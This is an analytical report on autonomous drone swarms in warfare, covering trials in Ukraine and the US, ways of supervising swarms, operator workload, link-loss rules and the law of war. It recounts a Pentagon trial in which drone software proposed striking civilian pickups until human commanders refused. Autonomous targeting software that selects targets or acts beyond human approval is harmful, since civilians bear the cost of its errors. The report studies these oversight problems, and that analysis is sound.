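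A Bloomberg reporter later watched a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of her article, describes the sequence. Five quadcopters rose from a cornfield and formed a V. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed, marked five separate patches on a British Cold War tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone then locked on to its patch and flew the last 200 metres on its own, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges. A Russian summary, RTVI's *Bloomberg*, agrees on the number of drones, the distance and the operator's choice of aim points.

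In this demonstration the software did much the same job as a guided missile, which tracks a target that a person has picked. The account mentions no way to call the drones back after the button press. At 20 metres per second, again an illustrative speed, the last run would take ten seconds.

Bloomberg also reported on a June 2026 trial in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, for which the Pentagon had picked 27 companies. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups that were civilian and outside the permitted area, but human commanders refused the targets. The defence official who described the incident suspected that the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota pickups in the desert.

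The official's account is the best public evidence that a human check can stop a wrong attack, and the official has no product to sell. It is also evidence that the drones were selecting targets and sometimes chose badly. But the official didn't name the companies, and the report doesn't give the number of proposed targets, the share that were wrong or the time commanders had to respond. Readers therefore can't calculate how often the software errs or how often people would miss its errors under fire. The official placed people somewhere between in and out of the loop, but described a commander confirming each target, which is in the loop by the usual definition.

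### Advertised and demonstrated autonomy

Swarmer's software is meant to handle up to 690 drones, but the largest test reported in 2025 had 25, and the usual mission had three. The company also cites more than 100,000 combat missions. In a description that the stock-listing research firm Renaissance Capital reproduces, the company claims only that drones with its operating system on board flew those missions "at varying degrees of autonomy". Some were presumably swarm missions, but the company does not say how many.

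Claims also become stronger as outlets repeat them. In the Journal's account, the operator supplied a zone and an order to engage. Cherevko (2025), a summary published the same day, omits the operator from its headline, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. In the Journal extract, Kupriienko says, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." DeepLearning.AI's summary attributes nearly the same words to the officer whose unit used the software, so a seller's claim appears to come from a customer.

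Auterion (2025) launched Nemyx as software that would let a drone swarm "strike multiple targets autonomously". In February 2026 the Polish site Chip.pl reported that the company expected Nemyx to be used in combat in Ukraine within months, and soon afterwards The Straits Times reported that this might already have happened. In late April, according to the defence publisher Janes, an Auterion representative still spoke of drones that "will be able to" use it. Bloomberg reported in August that Auterion's drones in Ukraine were attacking autonomously, but one at a time. These reports suggest that the company's drones had not yet fought there as a swarm.

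In Auterion's largest test, the operator may have been running two swarms of eleven drones rather than one of 22. The company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, that it had shown "swarms of 22 systems" with the US Marine Corps. Bloomberg mentions two Auterion swarms of eleven, which may be the same drones.

Developers in the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia say their group of five drones can destroy targets without an operator's intervention after take-off, ITC.ua reports. A Shahed drone on a preloaded route can do the same. The claim is significant only if the drones find the targets themselves, and the term "fully autonomous" doesn't establish that they do.

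Outside observers have seen drones attack points that an operator had marked, and a Pentagon official has described drones proposing targets by themselves and making some bad mistakes. A detailed official account also describes how the Perdix drones coordinated. In none of these cases is there an independent account of a group of drones finding, selecting and attacking a target with no person involved. Meier says the technology can already do this, and he may be right, since each step exists separately. But the steps would still need to be tested together, and the white pickups suggest where the combination might fail.

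### How many of these are swarms

Perdix is a swarm by the definition used so far, and so are Swarmer's trios and the Nemyx groups if they work as described. The V2U is a borderline case because its drones react to one another in only one way. Pasika's drones exchange messages while they circle, but the operator still assigns the targets. The bombers of Lasar's Group share a pilot, and the published account doesn't describe them coordinating with one another.

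Fewer systems count as swarms under stricter definitions. Kupriienko's requires every member to know everything about all the others, with no leader and no single point of failure. His company's usual mission may not meet this standard, since two bombers depend on one scout for their route. Pavlenko, a Ukrainian colonel quoted in a separate Janes report, requires coordinated drones to strike "without operator involvement", and concludes that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet".

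These definitions explain much of the disagreement about swarm use in Ukraine. Analysts told the Journal that Swarmer's attacks were the first known routine use of swarms in combat, and DeepLearning.AI's summary exaggerates in calling such swarms a "battlefield staple". RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, finds that nobody has used swarms there on any meaningful scale and uses the label "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" instead. The Journal's and RUSI's accounts are compatible, because one unit's hundred missions with three drones each can be routine for that unit and still be a tiny part of the war.

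Launching many drones together doesn't show that they coordinate as a swarm. In March 2026 Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots may also have flown the drones. Pavlenko points out that when Russia launches hundreds of drones together, they reach the target area at different times, like a salvo rather than a swarm.

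### What outsiders can't know about a single strike

Official statements can leave out how decisions were divided between drones and operators. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl, announced that the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones, on tasks such as reconnaissance. Dstl named the contractors and praised the partnership, but did not say what the drones decided or how often an operator had to step in. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a related experiment with American and Australian troops. The omission matters less for unarmed trials, although an army that plans to buy swarms has presumably recorded these details.

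Meier, the head of Auterion, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, several hundred of them with software that helps recognise the target. He added that a human commander always checks a target before the drone attacks. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he was unable to comment, so both claims come from the equipment's supplier alone.

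A video wouldn't confirm the assurance either, because footage from a drone's nose camera might look the same whether a commander had studied the target, approved it at a glance or never seen it. An approval also doesn't show that the operator could still reverse it. According to Chip.pl, each Nemyx drone continues its task if it loses all contact with the operator.

An investigator trying to establish what a person did in a particular strike would need the control station's time-stamped record showing what was on the screen, when the prompt appeared and was answered, which targets the operator had refused, and whether the radio link was working. Armed forces have a fair reason to keep these records secret, because they would help an enemy learn when to jam the link. But until an independent investigator can examine them, a statement that a human was in the loop describes how the system is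 supposed to work and can't be checked for any one attack.

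## How people limit and supervise a swarm

The person in charge of the ten-drone search has the most time to think before the drones take off. Limits set then also hold if the radio fails, as long as the software follows them. Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on armed drones that accompany crewed fighter jets, lists three things that an armed force can restrict in advance: how long a weapon operates, where it operates and which types of target it can attack. A commander can also cap the number of attacks.

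### Limits set before launch

An *area limit* keeps the drones inside the twenty square kilometres. This protects the village across the river, but not a family that drives into the search area an hour after launch. If the launcher leaves, the drones keep searching an area where every remaining vehicle may be civilian.

A *time limit* reduces the risk of attacking on outdated information. If the commander knows that the farmhouse will be empty until seven, the order should expire at seven. A shorter search also gives the software fewer chances to err. Suppose that 30 civilian vehicles cross the area each hour, that the software mistakes 1 in 100 of them for the launcher, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match is about 45 per cent over two hours (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) and 26 per cent over one hour, which is still high.

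A *target profile* limits the drones to attacking objects with particular features that a sensor can detect, such as shape and heat. A launcher would still match its profile if its crew were surrendering or the commander's own side had just captured it.

The profile may also change without the commander noticing. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the Swedish software company Scaleout's account of its own drone tests, says that arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target make recognition models less accurate over time. Scaleout's remedy is to retrain the models and send new versions to single drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". This keeps recognition up to date, but the commander may have approved only an earlier version of the profile.

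A *cap on attacks* is easy to enforce on one drone, but ten drones have to keep a shared count. If the commander allows one attack and a hill blocks contact between two groups of five, each group may count the attack as still available. If the first drone hits a decoy, the swarm has used its one attack and the launcher drives off. That will tempt the commander to set a higher cap next time. The most reliable way to limit the swarm to one attack is to put a warhead on only one drone.

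It also matters who writes the limits. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders of ships with the Aegis system write rules for each mission that restrict how the crew can use it, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Patriot operators choose among preset modes on a display. One argument she cites is that Aegis reflects the commander's intentions, while Patriot reflects those of its designers. A swarm with a menu of preset limits would resemble Patriot. Our operator might be able to select "armoured vehicles", but not "this launcher, unless it is beside the farmhouse".

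A Swedish test reported in September 2026 shows how much such limits can leave to software, although it involved a single drone rather than a swarm. According to *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Tom's Hardware), the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set its parameters, and a pilot stood by to take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

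People decided where the drone could act and what it should look for, and software chose the target vehicle. By the ICRC's definition, the drone was an autonomous weapon, supervised by a standby pilot. The "NATO" in the headlines refers to a start-up programme that gave Scaleout's project 100,000 euros, and no NATO purchase has followed. Tom's Hardware reports that the mission did not need communication. But the pilot can only step in over a working link, so the test probably didn't show what the drone does when an enemy cuts that link.

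Scaleout's article, which Tom's Hardware treats as describing a separate test, explains how such a ranking works. The software scores each detection with a weighted formula, and the drone pursues the target with the highest score. If a higher-scoring target appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without human approval. The people who set the weights thus influence every choice, but they can't know which vehicle will score highest. That test also used one drone, and Scaleout describes coordination among several as the next step.

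### Ways to command a group in flight

Once the drones are in the air, an operator can direct them in several ways, which differ in how much attention they take and how much they leave to the software.

*Choosing a behaviour* takes the least attention. The operator picks "search", "surround" or "follow", and the software works out the movements. The US Naval Postgraduate School was developing such "playbooks" when Verbruggen wrote, and she expected them to become the most common way to command swarms in battle. But the operator can only choose behaviours the designers thought of. If the launcher drives into a barn where people are working and the playbook has no entry for watching a barn, the operator has to use the closest behaviour available.

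*Changing a parameter*, such as the spacing between drones, adjusts a behaviour without replacing it, but the effects on the group are as hard to predict in flight as during development.

*Steering a leader* is closer to ordinary piloting. It needs a fast link and constant updates, and it works less well as the swarm grows because the operator influences most of the drones only indirectly. Nobody is watching the other drones while the operator flies the leader.

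*Marking areas* lets the operator draw a line around the woods so the drones search there first, or around the farmhouse so they stay away. This is easy to understand if the software treats the line as a firm rule. If the line only attracts or repels the drones, the operator needs to know how they will respond, and Verbruggen considers that method less suitable for beginners.

*Approving individual actions* gives the operator the most direct control over an attack. The operator's work grows with the number of targets the swarm proposes, even if the drones fly themselves.

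Real systems mix these methods. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one of the two teams in DARPA's OFFSET programme controlled its swarm. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and a commander in a virtual-reality headset triggered each phase. If something unexpected happened, the commander could draw an area or point to a building, choose a tactic and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. The commander could also select vehicles individually, but one commander called this "not only tedious, but error prone". Running the prepared plan took little effort, but the commander had no real way to change its structure during the mission, and one wrong trigger could badly disrupt it.

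### Steering capacity and approval time

Researchers call the number of robots that one operator can manage at once the *fan-out*. A standard estimate is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to attend to it. If each robot can run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 robots, a number called the *fan-out*. The operator has time to attend to six other robots while the first runs unattended.

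The estimate assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. If three get stuck at once, two have to wait. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) add in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a universal figure is impractical because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

Better autonomy raises the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time. If each drone can search for ten minutes on its own, the same formula gives a fan-out of 61. But a person still needs just as long to decide whether a truck is a launcher and who is standing next to it.

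If each of our ten drones proposes one target a minute, the operator gets 20 approval requests in two minutes. That leaves 6 seconds for each, including the time to switch between pictures. If a proper look takes 30 seconds, the operator can judge only four of the twenty, and the other sixteen must wait, lapse or go through without the operator's judgment. An operator may therefore be able to steer a swarm without trouble but approve its targets in name only.

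Including approvals in the formula supports the same warning. If each drone runs for 60 seconds between requests and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each request, the fan-out falls from 7 to 3.

An armed force that wants operators to give meaningful approval has to keep requests to a pace they can assess. It can make drones hold their proposals until an operator is free, require a higher match score, add operators or arm fewer drones. It also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If the drone attacks anyway, the operator has only a time-limited veto, and the swarm can attack without approval. All these safeguards reduce the speed or staff savings that made the swarm attractive.

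### Experiments on workload

Adams and colleagues conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types. They collected data over twelve shifts at the last OFFSET exercise, in November 2021, where two commanders took turns running the swarm. On the main days the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 virtual ones. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise, and software used these readings to calculate a workload score out of 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 3.2 per cent reached that level, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours.

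Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its controls for several hours a week, so the result describes experts rather than newly trained soldiers. The team could not combine its eye tracker with the headset, so it took the visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single large drone. This is a large gap in the measurements because the job consists mostly of looking at a display. The noise meter also failed on every shift, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values around the average.

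The study's main weakness as evidence about armed swarms is that its targets were printed tags, which the drones' cameras could read easily. The number on each tag told the software whether it represented a civilian, an enemy fighter or a bomb, so commanders didn't have to identify targets from unclear images. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might raise the workload. The programme had tried live video at earlier exercises, but found it of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections. The study is good evidence that a highly trained person can steer about a hundred vehicles, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that person could judge the attacks a swarm proposes.

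The average also does not show when the overload occurred. One commander felt overloaded when the vehicles' reported positions fell at least half a minute behind, but kept assigning tasks and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." IEEE Spectrum describes the controllers as overwhelmed only briefly, which is a fair summary of the scores, but half an hour of overload matters much more if it comes when drones are about to attack.

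Many other people helped each commander by laying out the vehicles, changing batteries and watching for accidents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided its work into five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. That commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. An army should therefore budget for a crew even if it buys a "one operator" swarm.

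Hunt and colleagues studied a narrower problem, how changes in a swarm's size affect the person watching it. A swarm shrinks when drones fail or leave for another job, and it grows when others join. In two online studies with 34 participants in total, people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones flying as a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Compared with viewers whose swarm stayed the same size, viewers reported the same workload or less after a small increase in drones, and the same workload or more after a small decrease, as though some of the earlier strain remained. This pattern disappeared with larger changes, but viewers became less accurate when the swarm grew by eight drones and more accurate when it shrank by eight.

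The differences were modest, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. Their results still suggest that a control station should add drones a few at a time, and that taking two drones away from a struggling operator may not help much right away.

### Automation bias

Even with enough time, an operator may approve a wrong target because the software proposed it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Enemark cites a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, because they missed events the aid had failed to flag. They also followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

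Enemark attributes some of this trust to laziness and complacency, but he also argues that operators in fast, confusing combat may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine. Too much information has a similar effect, because accepting the software's answer saves effort. He thinks overtrust probably caused some of the incidents in which Patriot crews failed to override the system after it mistook friendly aircraft for enemy targets.

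Automation bias is hard to detect from an operator's record. If 19 out of 20 proposals are correct, someone who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time and may look like a careful supervisor. More accurate software makes the bias harder to spot, because if only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, an operator could finish a whole deployment without needing to refuse any. An armed force could measure the bias by planting false targets in exercises run at the pace of battle and counting how many its operators approve. The commanders who turned down the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial show that people can refuse, but one incident doesn't show how often they would.

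### Better displays and brain implants

Designers can make a swarm easier to supervise by displaying groups instead of single machines. The OFFSET commanders saw a three-dimensional model of the town, in which vehicles on the same task shared a colour. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment and route. A ring around each known threat marked its range, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and similar summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to check individual robots to find out what has gone wrong.

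A summary is better suited to steering a swarm than to approving attacks. A coloured patch over the woods may be enough to show the operator that the search is going well, but to judge the truck, they need the detail that a summary leaves out. The OFFSET display also hid objects that the software rated less relevant, though the commander could bring them back. An approval screen should probably instead put evidence against the attack first, such as people nearby or a second drone's failure to find a match when it checked the same truck.

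Some military researchers would rather speed up the operator. Enemark cites a 2019 US Army report predicting that, by 2050 or sooner, implants would connect people's brains directly to weapon systems such as drones. He examines this idea for fighter pilots, who might each supervise up to five armed drones under American plans. He accepts that such a *brain-computer interface* might let a pilot intervene faster and prevent some unjust harm, but argues that two ethical drawbacks outweigh this benefit.

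A prisoner no longer counts as a combatant. Enemark argues that the interface would undermine this status for a captured pilot and expose the pilot to harm, presumably because a captor could not easily separate the person from the weapon. The interface would also weaken the pilot's moral agency, because when a machine takes part in forming a decision, it is harder to say that the decision is the pilot's own.

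The argument about prisoners depends on the device, since a captor can take away a headset. The argument about agency is harder to answer, because a person is kept in the loop for their judgement. Even if both objections failed, implants would do little for our operator. Much of the 30 seconds spent on a truck goes on waiting for evidence, such as a view of its far side, and an implant would not speed up the third drone's flight round the barn.

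### Verbruggen's list seven years later

In 2019, Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were a few decades away. That forecast was wrong if Swarmer's teams of three drones count as swarms, but her list of control problems has proved more accurate.

She started with the operator's mental workload, which rises with every added drone because there are more machines and interactions to follow. The OFFSET results largely resolve this concern for steering, but not for decisions about targets.

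Verbruggen was also concerned that operators often misread what a swarm is doing and can't tell how it will respond to a command. Better displays help, but only if their data is current, as the OFFSET commanders found when the positions on their display lagged. Delays and limited bandwidth, which Verbruggen also warned about, remain problems. The OFFSET vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station and lost contact inside buildings. Engineers can design some functions to tolerate a poor link, as Phillips and colleagues did with collision avoidance, but they can't do the same for human approval.

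A swarm needs time to rearrange itself after an order, and a second order given too soon can make things worse. For example, if a scattered swarm is already regrouping, repeated orders to regroup may scatter it further. Operators therefore sometimes have to wait, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". Waiting is hard for an operator who thinks the swarm is about to hit the wrong vehicle.

Verbruggen also listed the difficulty of predicting and testing emergent behaviour. Researchers have since made partial progress on this with proofs and simulations. She also cited researchers who doubted that an operator could always abort a mission once a swarm began to behave dangerously. There seems to be less public evidence on this than on the other problems she listed. Companies describe in some detail how their drones attack together, but rarely report how often a stop order reached all of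 them.

### When the link fails

Every remotely supervised drone needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the operator. There are four basic options:

| Rule | In the ten-drone search | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The drones fly back to the launch point | The drones, and anyone near the target | The search ends, and the enemy may follow the drones to their crew |
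| Loiter | The drones circle until contact resumes | The chance to go on with a person in charge | Batteries run down while the enemy can shoot at the drones |
| Abort | The drones break off any attack, then land or destroy themselves at a preset place | People near the target, and the technology if the drones destroy themselves | Lost drones, and possibly live warheads on the ground |
| Continue | The drones go on searching and attacking | The mission | An attack based on outdated information, which nobody can call off |

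If drones return, loiter or abort when they lose their link, an enemy with a jammer can send ten of them home or keep them circling until their batteries run out, without shooting any down. Once the enemy has learned the rule, the swarm is useless wherever there is a jammer. Returning is also of little use for a drone built to crash into its target. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a strong reason to let drones continue without a link, and manufacturers advertise that ability. Scaleout calls autonomy "a prerequisite for mission success" where communications are poor. When its drone loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit if it finds the target again.

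An armed force can set different rules for different drones and attacks when contact is lost. Unarmed drones could continue the search while armed ones loiter. A drone could carry out an attack that a person had already approved for a short time after losing contact, but any new attack would need a new order. If approval lapsed 30 seconds after contact was lost, a drone about to hit a launcher could still do so despite jamming, but it couldn't go looking for another one. Jamming would still stop some attacks. An armed force that refuses to accept this has decided to attack without supervision whenever the enemy jams the link, even if its manuals require a human in the loop.

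Keeping a record during the blackout is useful but doesn't restore control. Tom's Hardware describes a test with the Swedish Air Force in which Scaleout's team cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory. The computer kept analysing images and storing detections, and after reconnection it sent critical alerts before routine data. An operator who read such a log after an armed mission would learn of any attack only after it had happened.

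The drones in a swarm can also lose contact with each other. Suppose four drones are attacking a truck and the operator orders them to stop, but only three receive the order and the fourth continues. If the software replaces missing drones, it may also treat the three that turned away as losses and send others to attack the truck. To prevent this, designers have to make the stop order cancel the target for the whole swarm. Each drone would pass the order on, and a drone that rejoined later would receive it before doing anything else.

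### When a stop command arrives too late

A stop command works only if there is enough flight time left for the operator to notice the problem and decide, for the signal to arrive and for the drone to turn away. Suppose a tractor pulls up beside the target truck when the drone is 300 metres away and flying at 20 metres per second, which leaves 15 seconds. If noticing takes 4 seconds, deciding 5, transmission 2 and the turn 3, the drone turns away with one second to spare. These figures are illustrative, but for any drone, the total delay multiplied by the speed gives the distance within which nobody can stop the attack. Here that distance is 280 metres. At 40 metres per second, with the same delay, it is 560 metres.

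A delay in the picture also reduces the 15 seconds the operator has to act. With the half-minute lag that the OFFSET commander described, the operator would see the drone 300 metres away 15 seconds after it had hit the truck. Enemark puts the extra delay in controlling a drone by satellite from another continent at only a few seconds, but even a three-second delay would use up a fifth of the time available here, and the tractor driver would be killed as a result.

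Stopping several drones one at a time takes longer still. If four drones attack together and each stop order takes two seconds to enter, the operator sends the last one six seconds after the first. A single order to the whole group avoids this delay, as long as every drone receives it.

A drone that breaks off an attack also needs a safe path away from the target. A quadcopter can brake and hover, but a winged drone has to keep flying. If it swerves away from a truck at the last moment, it may carry its warhead into a farmhouse behind it. Engineers can calculate before launch the last point at which the drone can safely break off. If the control station displays that point, the operator can check the truck one final time before the drone reaches it.

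## Whether swarm attacks can comply with the law of war

An operator who can still call off an attack needs to know when the law requires doing so. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but the ICRC regards its main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

Suppose a commander sends ten armed drones to attack military vehicles in a district on the edge of a town between two and three o'clock. The software chooses the vehicles, and an operator can stop the drones. Before launch, scouts report that the residents have fled. The hour then goes like this:

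- At 2.10, four drones destroy three armoured vehicles in a factory yard. One of the vehicles takes two drones.
- At 2.20, nearby shelling pauses and families drive back to fetch food and clothes.
- At 2.40, one drone hits an armoured vehicle on a bridge. Another hits one beside a school three kilometres away, where some of the families have stopped.

The commander knows none of this at two o'clock. According to the ICRC, the commander must judge every strike the swarm could make, anywhere in the district at any time in the hour, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. If residents came back during every earlier lull in the shelling, their return was foreseeable and the commander should have planned for it. If nobody could have expected it, the launch may have been lawful, but the commander still has duties once the families arrive.

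### Distinction

Articles 48 and 52 of Additional Protocol I allow attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies almost anywhere, but a baker's van that carries soldiers to the front qualifies only while it is doing so.

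Whether the order is lawful therefore depends heavily on which vehicles the target profile counts as military. If the profile covers only tanks and armoured carriers, the commander can be fairly sure at two o'clock that anything matching it at 2.40 will still be a lawful target. If it also covers the pickups that enemy soldiers drive, the commander can't be sure, because the families drive pickups too. Article 52(3) adds that, in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

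Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC would consider our mission indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, or didn't know what else might trigger them. The families' return makes such strikes more likely. If the software mistakes 1 in 200 civilian vehicles for a target, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 per cent with two civilian vehicles in the district and 18 per cent with forty (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). These figures are illustrative and assume independent errors. The Protocol sets no percentage at which an attack becomes indiscriminate, so the commander has to make that judgement.

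*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle, define the weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces are developing and using them. The principle forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately. It doesn't require a weapon that never errs, so a commander who aims at tanks and hits a van by mistake has not necessarily broken it. The paper's correction is fair, but this defence is open only to a commander who had good reason to expect few such mistakes, which becomes harder to show as an attack goes on.

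Soldiers can also gain protection during the mission. Article 41 forbids attacking people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. For example, a crew may climb out of its vehicle with raised hands while a second drone is on its way. The ICRC warns that swarms aimed directly at people could also violate Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Drones that keep striking because they can't recognise surrender may leave nobody alive.

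The ICRC goes further, arguing that a commander can predict a complex swarm's emergent behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and so could hardly anticipate and limit its effects. It concludes that such swarms, when based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere. This seems too broad, because gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land, and Phillips and colleagues' braking software kept drones apart without predicting their paths. A commander needs dependable limits on what the swarm can strike, which some swarms may have and others lack. SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute, reports wide agreement that unpredictability can seriously impede compliance, but continuing debate over whether it alone can justify a ban.

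### Proportionality

The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), lets an attacker weigh only a "concrete and direct military advantage" against the expected civilian harm, which rules out speculative gains. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what was foreseeable when the attacker decided to launch it, even if the actual harm turns out to be greater or smaller.

At two o'clock, with the residents gone, the expected direct harm looks low, but the commander must also consider reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however distant. If the bridge carries the town's water main, that includes harm to people left without water, even if nobody is on the bridge.

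The military advantage can also shrink during the hour. If the losses in the factory yard make the rest of the enemy unit retreat, destroying the vehicle beside the school gains the attacker less than it would have at two o'clock, while the risk to civilians there has risen. Software that ranks vehicles by type would still give it the same score. To keep the swarm's limits in line with such changes, a commander has to update them or choose a mission short enough for the first judgement to stay valid.

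### Precautions

Article 57 lists duties that apply before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives (57(2)(a)(i)) and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)). They must give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it (57(2)(c)). An attacker must call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not lawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm (57(2)(b)).

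Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object to be engaged. He breaks the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status and singling out the target. A report that enemy armour is somewhere in the district therefore does not complete the verification. In our mission, nobody could single out the vehicle beside the school before launch, because nobody had found it. Either a person checks it after launch or the commander relies on limits tight enough to make any match a lawful target.

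Once the families return, the duty to stop the attack depends largely on whether their presence "becomes apparent". If the operator sees their cars on video at 2.22, the operator must at least hold back strikes where the families are. If the software discards pictures of civilian vehicles to keep the display clear, their presence doesn't become apparent to anyone. That would be a poor excuse, because the ICRC holds that commanders must keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. The ICRC would also not accept the excuse that the drones were too fast to stop. If the commander could feasibly have used a slower weapon that allowed a person to intervene, Article 57 may have required that choice.

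*Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a study at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reports that the main participants in the debate disagree about whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack. Musco Eklund also warns against definitions of control that would conflict with existing weapons that nobody disputes. Many missiles can't be recalled after launch, and a strict duty to allow cancellation might outlaw them. But families have little time to drive into the area during a missile's thirty-second flight, while our swarm leaves them an hour.

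### One attack or six

Most of these duties apply to each "attack", which Article 49(1) defines only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers disagree about how much of a swarm's mission one attack can cover. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that people underrate this disagreement and that it holds back both theory and diplomacy on autonomous weapons. If every shot is an attack that needs its own human judgement, the law rules out these weapons, but if everything after one activation is a single attack, a commander can authorise many shots with one decision.

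The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates this with a system that fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks at noon and six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes at three. That makes thirteen attacks if each shot counts and eight if each tank counts. Kwik's own method, which groups strikes that are close in time and space, gives five, presumably one for the platoon and one for each of the scattered tanks. Our mission produces a similar spread:

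| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the hour | How the commander judges the strike beside the school |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone's strike | 6 | Separately |
| All strikes on one vehicle | 5 | Separately |
| Strikes close together in time and place | 3 | Separately, because that vehicle stands alone |
| Everything after one launch | 1 | As part of the whole hour |

Whether the strikes are judged separately or together can change the result of the proportionality test. Suppose the commander expects the strike beside the school to kill four civilians and the other strikes to kill none. Four deaths for one armoured vehicle may well be excessive if that strike is judged alone. If all the strikes in that hour are judged together, the four deaths are weighed against five vehicles, which is easier to defend, although the people beside the school are in the same danger. Grouping can also count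 against the attacker. Two strikes might each block one road to a hospital, and only someone who considers them together would see that they cut it off.

Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should measure military advantage across the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits. The attack must be a finite event, and its strikes must be connected, as when loitering weapons destroy several radars of one air-defence system. Even then, the ICRC weighs each strike's harm against the advantage that strike adds to the larger attack. By that test, the three clean hits in the factory yard can't make up for four deaths at the school. If the only connection between the five vehicles is that they were in the same district at the same hour, the commander must assess the advantage of each strike separately.

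The scope of the duty to cancel depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the duty applies for the full hour, but it is unclear whether danger at the school obliges the commander to stop the strike on the bridge. If each strike is a separate attack that begins when a drone selects its target, the duty to cancel might start only seconds before impact. Until then, the commander would have only the general duty of constant care in Article 57(1).

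The ICRC avoids both problems by treating each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. The attack on the vehicle beside the school would then have started at two o'clock, leaving forty minutes to call it off. The ICRC compares this to laying a landmine, which triggers several duties that usually apply to attacks. This is a little odd, because an attack exists before anyone or anything has picked its target, and nobody can count the attacks until the mission is over. But it keeps the commander responsible for each strike from activation.

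### Control over individual attacks and its critics

On the ICRC's reading of existing law, the commander can judge all the possible strikes in advance if the limits are tight enough. Roff and Moyes would demand more of the commander by requiring a new human order before each attack. Under Kwik's grouping, the swarm would then have to stop for an order before it struck at the bridge and again before it struck at the school.

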